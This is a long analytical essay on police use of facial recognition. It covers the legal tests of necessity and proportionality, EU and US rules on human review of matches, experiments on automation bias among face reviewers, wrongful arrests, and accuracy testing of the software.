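An arrest count shows only that the cameras led officers to wanted people. Nobody has published a figure for how many of the 173 ordinary policing would have caught in the same six months. If it were 100, a number chosen only for illustration, the cameras would have added 73 arrests, and each added arrest would have taken about 6,400 scans instead of 2,700.

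Police could estimate how many arrests the cameras add by taking 2,000 people wanted on minor warrants, putting a random half on the watchlist and comparing how many from each half they arrested in six months. Any sizeable difference would be due to the cameras. To show that less intrusive methods would not have worked as well, the force would also have to use extra officers or home visits to find the people left off the list. Otherwise it would be comparing the cameras with doing nothing new.

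The Home Office also reports that crime in the Croydon area fell 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell 21%. Crime can fall for many reasons, and the department gives no figure for similar areas without cameras.

Retrospective searches have the same gap. In November 2026 the police inspectorate criticised forces' record-keeping, which was too poor for them to show clearly that the software had improved their performance. The software may still have helped, but a force can't use missing records to show that it was necessary.

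Supporters of police use reply that the alternatives are much worse. Al Murray, the director of the policing body PoliceAI, said the software helps officers find wanted offenders more quickly and spend more time protecting victims. The legal test helps supporters because it requires police to show only that a less intrusive method would unacceptably compromise the aim, not that every other method would fail. No team of officers can memorise 17,000 faces, and repeated visits to old addresses take time and may find nobody.

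This reply is strongest for people who have disappeared and weaker for registered sex offenders, who must give the police their address. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers using the software stopped 86 of them and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration rules. A home visit could check whether an offender still lives where he says he does, but not whether he went to an event a court had told him to avoid, so the cameras may be necessary for enforcing some orders and not others.

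### A system that never errs

Software that never made a mistake would spare people like Choudhury and Thompson, but scanning would still need justification, because it would still process the face of everyone who passed. In Glukhin's case, the court held that the police had violated his rights even though they had found the right man.

The UK Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* takes the opposing view. It argues that because police could lawfully post scores of officers with perfect memories at a public gathering to look for 800 wanted people, they should be able to have a computer do it more cheaply. The Court of Appeal gave four reasons for treating the cameras differently from ordinary police observation: the technology is new, it processes large numbers of people who are of no interest to the police, the law classes the data as sensitive, and the processing is automated. The novelty will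 fade with time, but the other three reasons will remain even if accuracy improves.

Perfect accuracy could even increase the harm in some places, because someone who wants to protest without being identified has more to fear from a system that always recognises them. Carlo told the court that she stayed away from an anti-monarchy demonstration at the King's Coronation after police announced that they would use live facial recognition there.

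Whether the flawless system was necessary would depend on the search. Police looking for an abducted child in a crowded station might have no other method that is fast enough. They would not need the system to serve a warrant on a man who is at home every evening. Accuracy still matters, because a system that misses most of the people on its list does little to achieve its aim, and one that flags many strangers does more harm. Error rates help show whether a search is worthwhile, but they cannot establish that police needed to make it.

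### The government's plan and its critics

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced a law to make clear that police use of facial recognition must be "intelligence led and proportionate". Officers would use it only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. The Home Office also promises a new oversight body, and specific powers and duties for those who use the technology, in its response to a public consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

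The announced wording is loose because wanted people could be present in almost any town centre. The Court of Appeal had suggested a stricter test, reasonable grounds to think that they would be present. The announcement does not require police to consider less intrusive means first, although the strict necessity standard in data protection law already does. It also contains no closed list of crimes. London's hotspot watchlists may include people suspected of theft, fraud, criminal damage and immigration offences, most of which are not on the EU's list.

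William Webster, the UK's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November but asked how necessity and proportionality would be measured. According to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*, he also wants to know which safeguards Parliament will put in the law and which it will leave to a code of practice. That choice affects how easily ministers could weaken the safeguards later.

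The April judgment supports the legality of the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition, but the judges said they were not assessing the merits of the technology. Police leaders regard the present rules as sound. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports that Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, called the judgment a victory for public safety.

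Carlo promised an appeal. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, she said police should reserve the cameras for the most serious cases, a position much closer to the EU's list than to a ban. Amnesty International wants governments to prohibit facial recognition for mass surveillance altogether. One argument for prohibition is that a network built for a narrow purpose is rarely used only for that purpose. Moscow had about 3,000 live facial recognition cameras in 2017 and about 175,000 three years later, and police used the system to catch a man who had carried a cardboard figure. Defenders of regulated use can answer that British and EU law set limits, whereas Russian law set almost none. A complete ban would also rule out the search for the abducted child, so its supporters have to argue that giving up such searches is better than relying on police and courts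 to keep the exceptions narrow.

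## What counts as a human decision

Even a necessary search can lead police to the wrong person, so most rules on identification systems require a person to make a decision before the result is used against anyone. The rules differ widely on what that person must do, and under some of them, little more than signing off on the software's result would be enough.

### Approving, stopping and watching

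People can have three degrees of control over an identification system, which military writers call, from strongest to weakest, having a human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and nothing happens until a person agrees, as when an officer gets a live facial recognition alert and decides whether to approach the passer-by. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, some warships carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles while an operator stands ready to halt them. With a human out of the loop, no person can act in time to stop the system.

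A system that needs a person's approval does not act if that person does nothing, so a passer-by walks on if a distracted officer ignores an alert. If the person only has the power to stop the system, it acts unless they intervene, so a gun fires if its distracted operator ignores the screen.

A stop button gives an operator control only if there is enough time to use it. If an operator needs six seconds to recognise a mistake and press the button, but the gun fires four seconds after it detects a target, the operator cannot prevent the shot.

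Within one system, people can also have more control over some actions than others. In live facial recognition, an officer approves each stop, but the software alone filters out faces that score below the threshold. Officers never see those faces, so nobody reviews the false negatives.

### When approval is only nominal

Approving an action counts as a human decision only if the reviewer is competent, has the authority to refuse, has enough time to look, and has some information that the software did not supply. For a face match, competence means knowing how the software fails and how to compare two faces.

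That last condition is easy to overlook because a reviewer who compares the two photographs seems to be making a fresh judgment. The comparison can catch an obvious error, such as a 20-year age gap. But the software picked the candidate because he looks like the person in the image, so confirming the resemblance adds little. Alvi Choudhury's work meetings in Southampton were evidence that didn't depend on his appearance, and they suggested he was the wrong man.

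Fingerprint examiners have made the same mistake. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) recounts the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American whom the FBI linked to the 2004 train bombings in Madrid. Spanish police had found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The FBI's database returned 20 candidates, including Mayfield, and the bureau declared a "100% positive identification". The Spanish police disagreed and later matched the print to someone else. The FBI's examiners were experts and free to reject him, but they had no evidence that placed him in Spain, only a similarity between fingerprints that a computer had found by searching a very large collection.

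### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these conditions into legal duties. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including remote biometric identification. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must provide the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
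- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against one's own evidence;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The list covers competence and authority. It omits time and information from outside the system, which a supplier could not guarantee because the police force decides how many matches an operator must check in an hour and whether the operator sees the rest of the case file. Article 26 separately requires the force to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to give them the necessary support. That support might include time, but Article 26 sets no minimum.

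For remote biometric identification, Article 14 adds a stricter rule that nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one wrong match in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one in 25. If the same lookalikes fool both of them, the figure stays at one in five. Reviewing separately stops one reviewer from copying the other, but it does not make close resemblances easier to judge.

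The two-person rule covers only some face matching. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a remote system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. A passport gate that checks a traveller against one photograph falls outside this definition. The phone app that officers use on someone they have already stopped is harder to classify, because it searches a database but the person is in front of the camera.

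EU or national law can set aside the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the legislature considers it disproportionate, and Article 14 gives no test for disproportionality. If a country used this exception in full, its police could be exempt from the rule while a stadium with lawful grounds to scan its visitors still had to follow it.

The exception to the two-person rule makes some sense for live use, since an officer alone at a station may have seconds to stop a man leading away a missing child. It makes much less sense for retrospective searches, where a second reviewer usually adds only a little time. Police in New York and Detroit already require more than one person to check such a match. The exception removes only that rule, so the supplier must still enable overseers to do everything else on the list.

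These requirements do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments moved the start date for this class of high-risk system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

### Five wrong matches in six

EU judges had already considered what a human check must involve, in a case about airline passengers. A 2016 directive requires airlines to send governments the booking records of everyone flying into or out of the EU, including travel dates, contact details and means of payment. A national passenger information unit uses software to compare the records with databases of wanted people and objects and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights association, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the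 Belgian law implementing the directive.

In June 2022, in case C-817/19, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the Passenger Name Record Directive, on a narrow reading, despite the high error rate of the automated passenger screening. In 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed the matches individually found that at least five out of six people flagged were false positives. The court accepted that these errors limited the system's usefulness, but noted that it had identified some passengers who posed a risk. It held that the system's suitability depended essentially on the human review that followed.

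They therefore require staff to review every match individually "by non-automated means", and each state to give staff objective criteria for doing so. The criteria must help staff establish whether the passenger may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the software's results are discriminatory. If the review does not establish reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the match to the police. The unit must also keep records of its reviews. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.

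The judges also barred the units from using machine learning that changes its own criteria without human intervention or review. They reasoned that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had flagged someone, which would make individual review pointless and leave the passenger unable to challenge the result. This reasoning applies less well to face recognition, because a reviewer who cannot find out why the network gave a score can still compare the two photographs and disagree. A reviewer who learns only that a passenger's bookings fit a suspicious pattern needs to know the pattern to judge the result.

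*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), from the digital rights network EDRi, called the outcome regrettable. Others share this unease, and a critic can fairly ask how software whose matches are wrong five times in six could be suitable, however careful the staff. The answer depends on what happens to people before staff review the matches. If staff discard the wrong matches at their desks, an innocent passenger loses some privacy but makes the connecting flight. If they approve matches without checking them, most of the people police question at the airport will have been flagged by mistake.

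The same figure also shows that the reviewers were not simply approving whatever the software produced, since they rejected at least five matches in six. It does not show how many of the matches they accepted were also wrong.

### A match as a lead

Some rules forbid police to act on a match alone. In the EU, police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely because of a live facial recognition match. The EU's passenger data directive contains a similar ban. Many American rules tie the ban to probable cause, the reasonable grounds police must have for believing someone committed a crime before making an arrest.

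The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) describes how New York City's police review possible matches. The software returns a pool of candidates, and a trained investigator compares each one with the image from the crime, looking at features such as ears, hairline and scars. Colleagues then review the chosen candidate, and a supervisor makes the final decision to approve or reject it. An approved match is only a lead, and it does not justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant until the detective on the case finds corroborating evidence.

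The department states that it has never arrested anyone solely because of a facial recognition result. This does not rule out arrests based on a match and one weak piece of further evidence. The rules on arrests do not specify how strong the corroboration must be, or whether a witness picking the same man out of a set of photographs is enough.

In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, at his home in front of his wife and two daughters for allegedly stealing watches from a shop. A facial recognition search using security camera footage had wrongly produced his picture, police had put his image in a photo lineup, and a witness had picked him. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls such a lineup "rigged" because it includes someone a computer has already chosen for looking like the culprit.

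Invented numbers can illustrate the objection. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit out of a lineup 60% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect with no special resemblance to the culprit 10% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by 60/10, or six. But if software chose an innocent suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, the witness might pick him 50% of the time, so being picked would multiply the odds by only 1.2. If the match had a 50% chance of being right before the lineup, the witness's choice would raise that to 86% in the first case and 55% in the second.

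Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024, paying him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The settlement holds police to a much tighter policy, which the court can enforce for four years (attached to U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice*, 2024). Police may search only still images, and only when investigating home invasions or serious violent crimes such as robbery and homicide. They may not put someone in a lineup because of a match unless independent evidence already links that person to the crime, and they may not arrest anyone based only on a match and a lineup.

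Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each match. Their report must disclose how many other photographs of the same person the database holds. This helps a reviewer spot doubtful matches. If the database contains six pictures of a man and the software returned only one, the likeness may come from that picture's lighting or angle.

According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), Detroit police replied that a policy they wrote after the Williams case already included three independent sign-offs. Extra sign-offs alone are weak protection because everyone who signs looks at the same two faces. Detroit police later arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match in 2023 and held her for 11 hours.

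Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026) reports that the force made 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, only one of which produced a lead. The settlement partly explains the decline, but the police chief had already announced new rules in August 2023. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police board, welcomed the decline and said the technology should be a last resort. The search counts do not show whether any crimes went unsolved as a result.

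Jones counts 13 American states that regulate police use of facial recognition, ten of which bar police from treating a match as the sole basis for probable cause. The wording varies by state. Maryland requires "additional, independently obtained evidence", and the ACLU of Maryland has urged the state police not to count a lineup as such evidence, for the same reason as in Detroit.

Some states also require "meaningful human review". Washington's 2020 law, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Meaningful human review* (2020), requires it for decisions with legal effects, including those in criminal justice. According to Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US*, the law requires only that reviewers have periodic training and the authority to alter the decision. Maria De-Arteaga, who studies human reviewers at the University of Texas at Austin, told Quartz that having a person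 present guarantees nothing, and that reviewers' time and training largely determine how well they catch mistakes. Washington is one of the ten states with a sole-basis rule, so its police also need further evidence before an arrest. Neither rule sets a minimum time for review.

### Ten seconds to act on an alert

Suppose an officer's phone shows an alert with two photographs, and the man in them is ten seconds from a station entrance. The officer is trained and free to ignore the alert. Ten seconds is enough time to reject a match of the wrong sex, but not to compare ears and scars as New York's investigators do. If the officer arrested the man at once, the decision would be human in name only, because the officer would have had too little time and no information beyond the alert.

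When an alert flags a man, an officer's decision to stop him and ask his name is easier to defend than a decision to arrest him. The alert gives the officer a reason to ask, and the conversation provides the time and information the officer lacked. An officer can therefore make a real decision to question someone based on one alert, but a decision to arrest him on that basis would be only nominal.

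Talking to the person a system has flagged works as a check only if the officer uses the conversation to test the match. The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson in London doubted the match but still left it to him to prove who he was.

A soldier with ten seconds to approve a strike usually has no later chance to check. American policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but sets no minimum time for exercising that judgment.

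Time pressure is much harder to excuse in retrospective searches. UK police make about 300,000 of these a year. At five minutes each, they would take trained operators 25,000 hours, the work of about 15 full-time staff nationwide.

### A reviewer who must justify every refusal

Suppose a reviewer with plenty of time and training may reject any match, but a superior asks for an explanation of every rejection and never of an approval. On paper the reviewer has full authority to refuse, but refusing is harder than approving.

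Let *W* be the cost the reviewer attaches to approving a wrong match, *M* the cost of rejecting a right one, and *E* the cost of the awkward conversation with the superior. A reviewer who thinks the match has a probability *q* of being wrong will refuse only when the expected cost of approving is higher:

q × W > (1 − q) × M + E

Rearranging gives:

q > (M + E) / (W + M)

Suppose each mistake carries a penalty of 1. If refusing adds no further penalty, the reviewer refuses any match that is more likely wrong than right. If the conversation adds a penalty of 0.5, the reviewer refuses only when at least 75% sure that the match is wrong. Once *E* is as large as *W*, the reviewer never refuses, even though the written rules have not changed.

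A superior may have good reason to question a reviewer's refusals, since a reviewer who rejects too many matches will let wanted people go. Questioning a sample of approvals just as closely would remove most of the bias toward approval.

Procedures also differ in how much weight a refusal carries. In Detroit, a match goes no further unless both examiners and the supervisor sign. In New York, the supervisor has the final say on any candidate and tells staff to continue investigating if reviewers disagree, so a reviewer who doubts a match can delay it but cannot block it.

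### Checklists and experiments

Inspectors would need some way to tell a real decision from a nominal one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test whether an organisation complies with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist covering, for example, whether the overseer has been trained, knows that people tend to trust the system too much, and has a stop button. Or researchers could run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period, and record whether the overseers detect and correct its errors.

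A checklist costs little, but oversight can pass it and still not work. An experiment measures whether oversight works, but it takes money and expertise, and the result may not apply in another setting. Reviewers who do well in a quiet office may do badly on a street with ten seconds to act. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment, and whether a software update or a change of staff should prompt a new one. For a face search, an auditor could slip known wrong matches into a reviewer's ordinary work and count the rejections. By the 3/n rule, a reviewer who rejected all 30 such matches might still approve up to one wrong match in ten.

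Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any oversight arrangement after the fact as the best possible. They suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That approach would miss cases where a reviewer must justify every refusal. An auditor would tick the boxes for training, authority and a stop button, get a clear result, and see no reason to run the experiment.

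## Whether human review catches the machine's errors

Governments that use face matching usually defend it by pointing to the people who check the results. The UK government's *Summary* (2025) reports laboratory tests that found large racial differences in the errors made by the national database's algorithm. It relies on checks by a trained operator and then an investigating officer to reduce the risk.

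Human review catches the software's errors only if reviewers can see that a match is wrong and are willing to reject it. Reviewers and software must also make most of their mistakes on different faces, because review cannot catch an error that both make. Psychologists have tested these assumptions in laboratories, and wrongful arrests provide some evidence from police work.

### Telling strangers apart

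People are very good at recognising faces they know but much worse at judging whether two photographs show the same stranger. On standard tests, the average person gets 10% to 30% of such pairs wrong, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, and some people barely do better than chance.

Reviewing the results of a search is even harder. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, copied a task that Australian passport staff do to catch people applying under a false name. Each participant saw an applicant's photograph and eight faces that commercial software had found in a database of more than a million passport pictures. Half of these sets of eight included an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had up to 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or report that they were absent.

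A group of 48 untrained people got 48% of the lists right, as did 24 passport officers, whose role involves checking about 60 such lists a day. Seven specialist facial examiners scored 69%. Years in the job made no difference within either staff group, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. The specialists did better because they chose a wrong face less often, though they missed the right face as often as everyone else. Avoiding wrong choices is the more valuable skill for police, since a wrong choice can lead to a wrongful arrest.

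Searching a large database makes the reviewer's job harder. In an older experiment, people who compared a face with ten others made errors 30% of the time, but researchers had chosen those ten from a small collection. Software that searches a million photographs can find much closer lookalikes. White and colleagues also used pictures taken years apart, which explains some of the misses but not why people so often chose someone when the applicant was not on the list.

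The software in that experiment is now more than a decade old, and a better algorithm is more likely to put the right person on the list. But when the right person isn't in the database, better software may return strangers who look more like that person. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2026) cites 2024 research suggesting that newer algorithms make the reviewer's task harder for this reason.

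In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a real surveillance image of a suspect and images of three lookalikes found online. Although participants could answer "none of them", only 37 did, while 110 identified one of the three as the robber. The participants were untrained members of the public, and most did badly on a later attention check, so the figure may exaggerate how often a police operator would make this mistake.

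One remedy is to choose reviewers by testing them, as White and colleagues recommend, because ability varies widely between people and is stable over time. About a decade ago, London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) set up a unit of "super-recognisers", officers with exceptional memory for faces. Mike Neville, the former detective who founded it, believes the force is neglecting them in favour of software. According to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026), he found that the Met identified 10,431 people from images in the year to March 2025, only 2,126 of them through software. These figures are a good reason to keep the officers, but weaker evidence that they can check the software, since an officer who names a burglar he has arrested before is recognising a familiar face rather than comparing unfamiliar ones.

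### Disagreeing with the software

Reviewers may accept the software's answer even when they can see a difference between two faces. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured this tendency, called automation bias, in 376 volunteers in Maryland. The volunteers judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from a computer or another human. The labels were unrelated to the truth, because each pair had one label for half of this second group and the opposite label for the other half.

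| Label on the pair | Different people, judged the same | Same person, judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The volunteers could still tell faces apart about as well as before, but the amount of likeness they needed before calling two faces the same had changed. The effect is modest, but police reviewers usually see a face because the software has suggested it, so they are closest to the "same person" row. For these reviewers, a confirmation multiplies the odds that a match is right by 72/25, or about three. If a match had an even chance of being right, a reviewer's approval would raise that chance to 74%, leaving roughly one chance in four that police had the wrong person.

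In more recent experiments, people answered before seeing the software's answer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After seeing a simulated system's answer, participants could change their own. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

The system's help raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's accuracy on its own. They rejected many of its correct answers and accepted many of its wrong ones. Each participant saw six pairs that the system got wrong, for a total of 774 judgments. In 138 of these, the participant first answered correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. Those who had been guessing switched most often. Participants also switched from a wrong answer to the system's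 correct one 1,513 times.

This supports using software to help people, but it is much weaker support for using people to catch the software's errors. Hua and colleagues expected people to accept more of those errors when they had less time to look. The results leaned that way, but there were only two system errors at each speed, so the difference could be chance. The photographs also disappeared before the verdict appeared, so participants could not look at them again, whereas a police operator can.

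How much the software's result influences people depends partly on how the screen presents it. Stewart and Kukucka randomly gave their three lookalikes "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. People rated whichever face had the 98 as most like the robber, but they were no more likely to identify him as the culprit. Randomly assigned biographical details did affect that choice, and participants most often picked the man whose file mentioned earlier convictions for similar crimes. Police databases of custody photographs can lead to the same mistake, since everyone in them has been arrested.

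The layout of the results also affects errors. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to look for a face in lists of 50, the number that Italy's police system always returns. When the face was not in the list, people made fewer false identifications if they saw several faces together on a screen than if they saw one at a time or scrolled through them in fours. Italian operators can choose between views of four and eight faces, so their choice may change how often they pick the wrong person.

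*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests withholding the algorithm's answer until the reviewer has given one. People in Hua's experiment answered first, but they still abandoned a correct judgment 138 times. Withholding the answer is also possible only when the reviewer has a single pair to compare, as at a passport gate. After a database search, a face appears on the reviewer's screen only because the software ranked it highly, so the reviewer already knows the software's answer.

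Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military aircraft identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If officers behave like the public, a brief introduction to AI could make them worse reviewers than no introduction.

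Field evidence from live facial recognition is older and more limited. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published an independent report in 2019 on the Metropolitan Police's early trials, six of which they had observed. Of the 42 alerts they could analyse, officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people. They lost four of them in the crowd, and 14 of the 22 they stopped were the wrong person. If all 16 dismissed alerts were also wrong, the officers caught 16 of 30 errors. Fussey and Murray thought that officers treated an alert as a reason to intervene unless they saw a reason not to.

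The cameras now produce far fewer false alerts, but officers seem to catch about the same share of them as before. In the year to September 2025, the system wrongly flagged ten people, and officers decided not to stop four of them. Ten cases are too few to show whether that share has changed. The people the current software wrongly flags may also look more like the people it mistakes them for, which would make its errors harder to spot.

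### What a second reviewer adds

Two reviewers who each approve 20% of wrong matches would let only 4% past them both if their mistakes were unrelated, but in practice their mistakes may partly overlap. Suppose that 15% of the wrong matches are such close lookalikes that everyone approves them. For each reviewer's overall rate to stay at 20%, the other 85% must get past a reviewer with probability *r*, where:

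0.15 + 0.85 × r = 0.20

This makes *r* about 0.06, and the share of wrong matches that gets past both reviewers is:

0.15 + 0.85 × r² ≈ 0.153

The second reviewer cut errors from 20% to about 15%. A third would bring them to 15.0%, an improvement that would hardly justify another salary.

Testing reviewers individually can't distinguish these two situations, because each reviewer approves 20% of wrong matches in both. An auditor would have to give several reviewers the same wrong matches and see whether they approve the same ones. Nobody has published such a test of police reviewers' decisions on real matches. There is some reason to expect a large overlap in their errors. Howard and colleagues point out that people and algorithms both judge faces by appearance, so similar features may mislead both, and some of the software's errors will be hard for any human to spot.

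Reviewers can also repeat each other's errors when one sees another's decision before making their own. In one experiment, labels attributed to a person swayed volunteers as much as labels attributed to a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgment than the computer's. A second examiner who opens a file marked "confirmed" is in much the same position. In the UK, the investigating officer receives a match only after an operator has confirmed it.

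Hua and colleagues cite studies in which researchers combined judgments that people and algorithms had made separately, and got better results than either gave alone. That method uses the human's opinion as one measurement among others, which is quite different from asking someone to approve or reject an answer already on the screen.

### What the reviewers know about a match

A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identity, and training could help reviewers treat it as a lead to investigate. The Home Office surveyed 779 users of the UK's national database in 2026, and Biometric Update reports that about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets that requirement. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

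Those 779 were 13% of about 6,000 eligible users. With a response rate this low, the result depends heavily on who chose to reply. Officers interested in the technology might be more likely to answer, in which case the real figure is worse, but so might officers with complaints about their training, in which case it is better. The respondents all have access to the database, and many investigators who receive its results have less training than they do.

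Police inspectors found the same confusion among less experienced investigators, who are also more likely to request searches, according to Biometric Update. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors' finding that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the software, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

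### Wrongful arrests

The American Civil Liberties Union had counted 14 people arrested after a wrong match in the United States by April 2026, and has since counted at least 15. Cuellar and colleagues note that in 2024 the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, counted at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them involving Black people. The two organisations may use different criteria, so the difference between their counts doesn't show how fast such arrests are increasing.

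Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that in August 2024 police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Robert Dillon of Fort Myers after software matched him to a video of a man trying to lure a child at a McDonald's. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested Jalil Richardson, whose time cards showed that he was at work during the crime. He says that before an officer sought a warrant, nobody contacted him or checked whether he had been in Florida.

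In the other Jacksonville arrest, a sex offender using a dating app sent an undercover officer two photographs copied from another man's Facebook page. Police searched a face database with the photographs, found the man pictured, a 38-year-old assistant manager at a supermarket, and arrested him. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, including a baby.

In that case the software correctly identified the man in the photographs, and any number of careful reviewers would have agreed. But police had failed to establish whether he was the person sending the photographs. Comparing faces could not settle that, though records from the dating app might have.

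In Alvi Choudhury's case, officers compared the two faces and wrongly approved the match despite the differences he later pointed out. Checking where he had been on the day of the burglary would have been a better test than comparing the photographs again. Big Brother Watch also cites a roofer from Harlesden in north-west London whose wrongful arrest ended in a court case.

These counts are minimums. To be counted, people have to learn that software led police to them, which officers may never mention, and then establish their innocence and reach a lawyer or journalist. People who have no alibi, who plead guilty to a lesser charge to get out of jail, or whom police question and let go are unlikely to be counted. The supermarket manager might not be counted either, because his match was correct. In Britain, some forces have not recorded how they use the searches, so a suspect may find no record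 of why police came to the door.

No one publishes how many arrests follow a match, or how many of those arrests turn out to be mistakes, so there is no error rate to support or contradict the claim that human review catches most errors. Police can reasonably make that claim because there are only a few known cases among a very large number of searches, and they may be right.

### Evidence that does not depend on the face

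Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies cause harm by making faulty software look safe and letting agencies and suppliers blame whoever approved the result. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

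The face matching experiments largely support the first part of this criticism. The best reply is that an officer can review a match by looking for corroboration instead of comparing two photographs. The officer can ask where the suspect was, whose phone was at the scene, or who was using the account, and the answers do not depend on what the suspect looks like.

Suppose a system makes 100 wrong matches, 15 of which are lookalikes that fool every reviewer. Two reviewers will approve about 15 of the wrong matches, and so will three. If an officer then checks the movements of those 15 people before any arrest, and the check clears 60% of innocent people, six wrong matches remain. The check works as well on lookalikes as on anyone else because two people who look alike are not usually in the same place.

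Corroboration is not always possible. A man who was at home asleep may be unable to prove it, and some crimes leave little evidence besides a face on a camera. Corroboration also takes time, which officers in a street or at a border gate may not have. It becomes another formality if police accept weak evidence, such as a witness picking out a person whom the software chose because he resembles the culprit.

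Green's criticism also applies to a corroboration requirement if nobody enforces it. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the face database that police around Jacksonville search, says that its results are never "matches" and that officers must investigate independently. It calls the failure to do so "a people problem". The arrests happened despite this rule. One way to enforce it would be to require officers who apply for an arrest warrant to list the evidence they found without the software, so that a judge could refuse the warrant if the list was empty.

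## Testing the software and setting accuracy limits in law

Checking a suspect's movements can stop a wrong match from leading to an arrest, but it does not reduce the number of wrong matches the software produces. Police can reduce that number by buying better software or raising the match threshold, and to choose well they need to know how often the software errs. Testers can find this out by running the software on photographs of known people, sending volunteers past live cameras, or studying the records of forces that use it.

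### Photographs of known people

NIST runs the best-known laboratory tests. Developers submit their software, and NIST tests it on photographs they have not seen, including police mugshots. NIST uses the same photographs for every product, so it can compare different products and successive versions of the same one. The UK's Police National Database uses a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, and NIST has recorded improvements in later versions, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

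To count false negatives, a tester stores one photograph of a person in the database, searches with another, and records whether the software returns the stored one. To count false positives, the tester removes the stored photograph, searches again, and records any match, which must be wrong.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software using this method. The testers used the same 401 volunteers and 180,000 custody images as in the Corsight test, and ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's picture in the database and 3,914 without it. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

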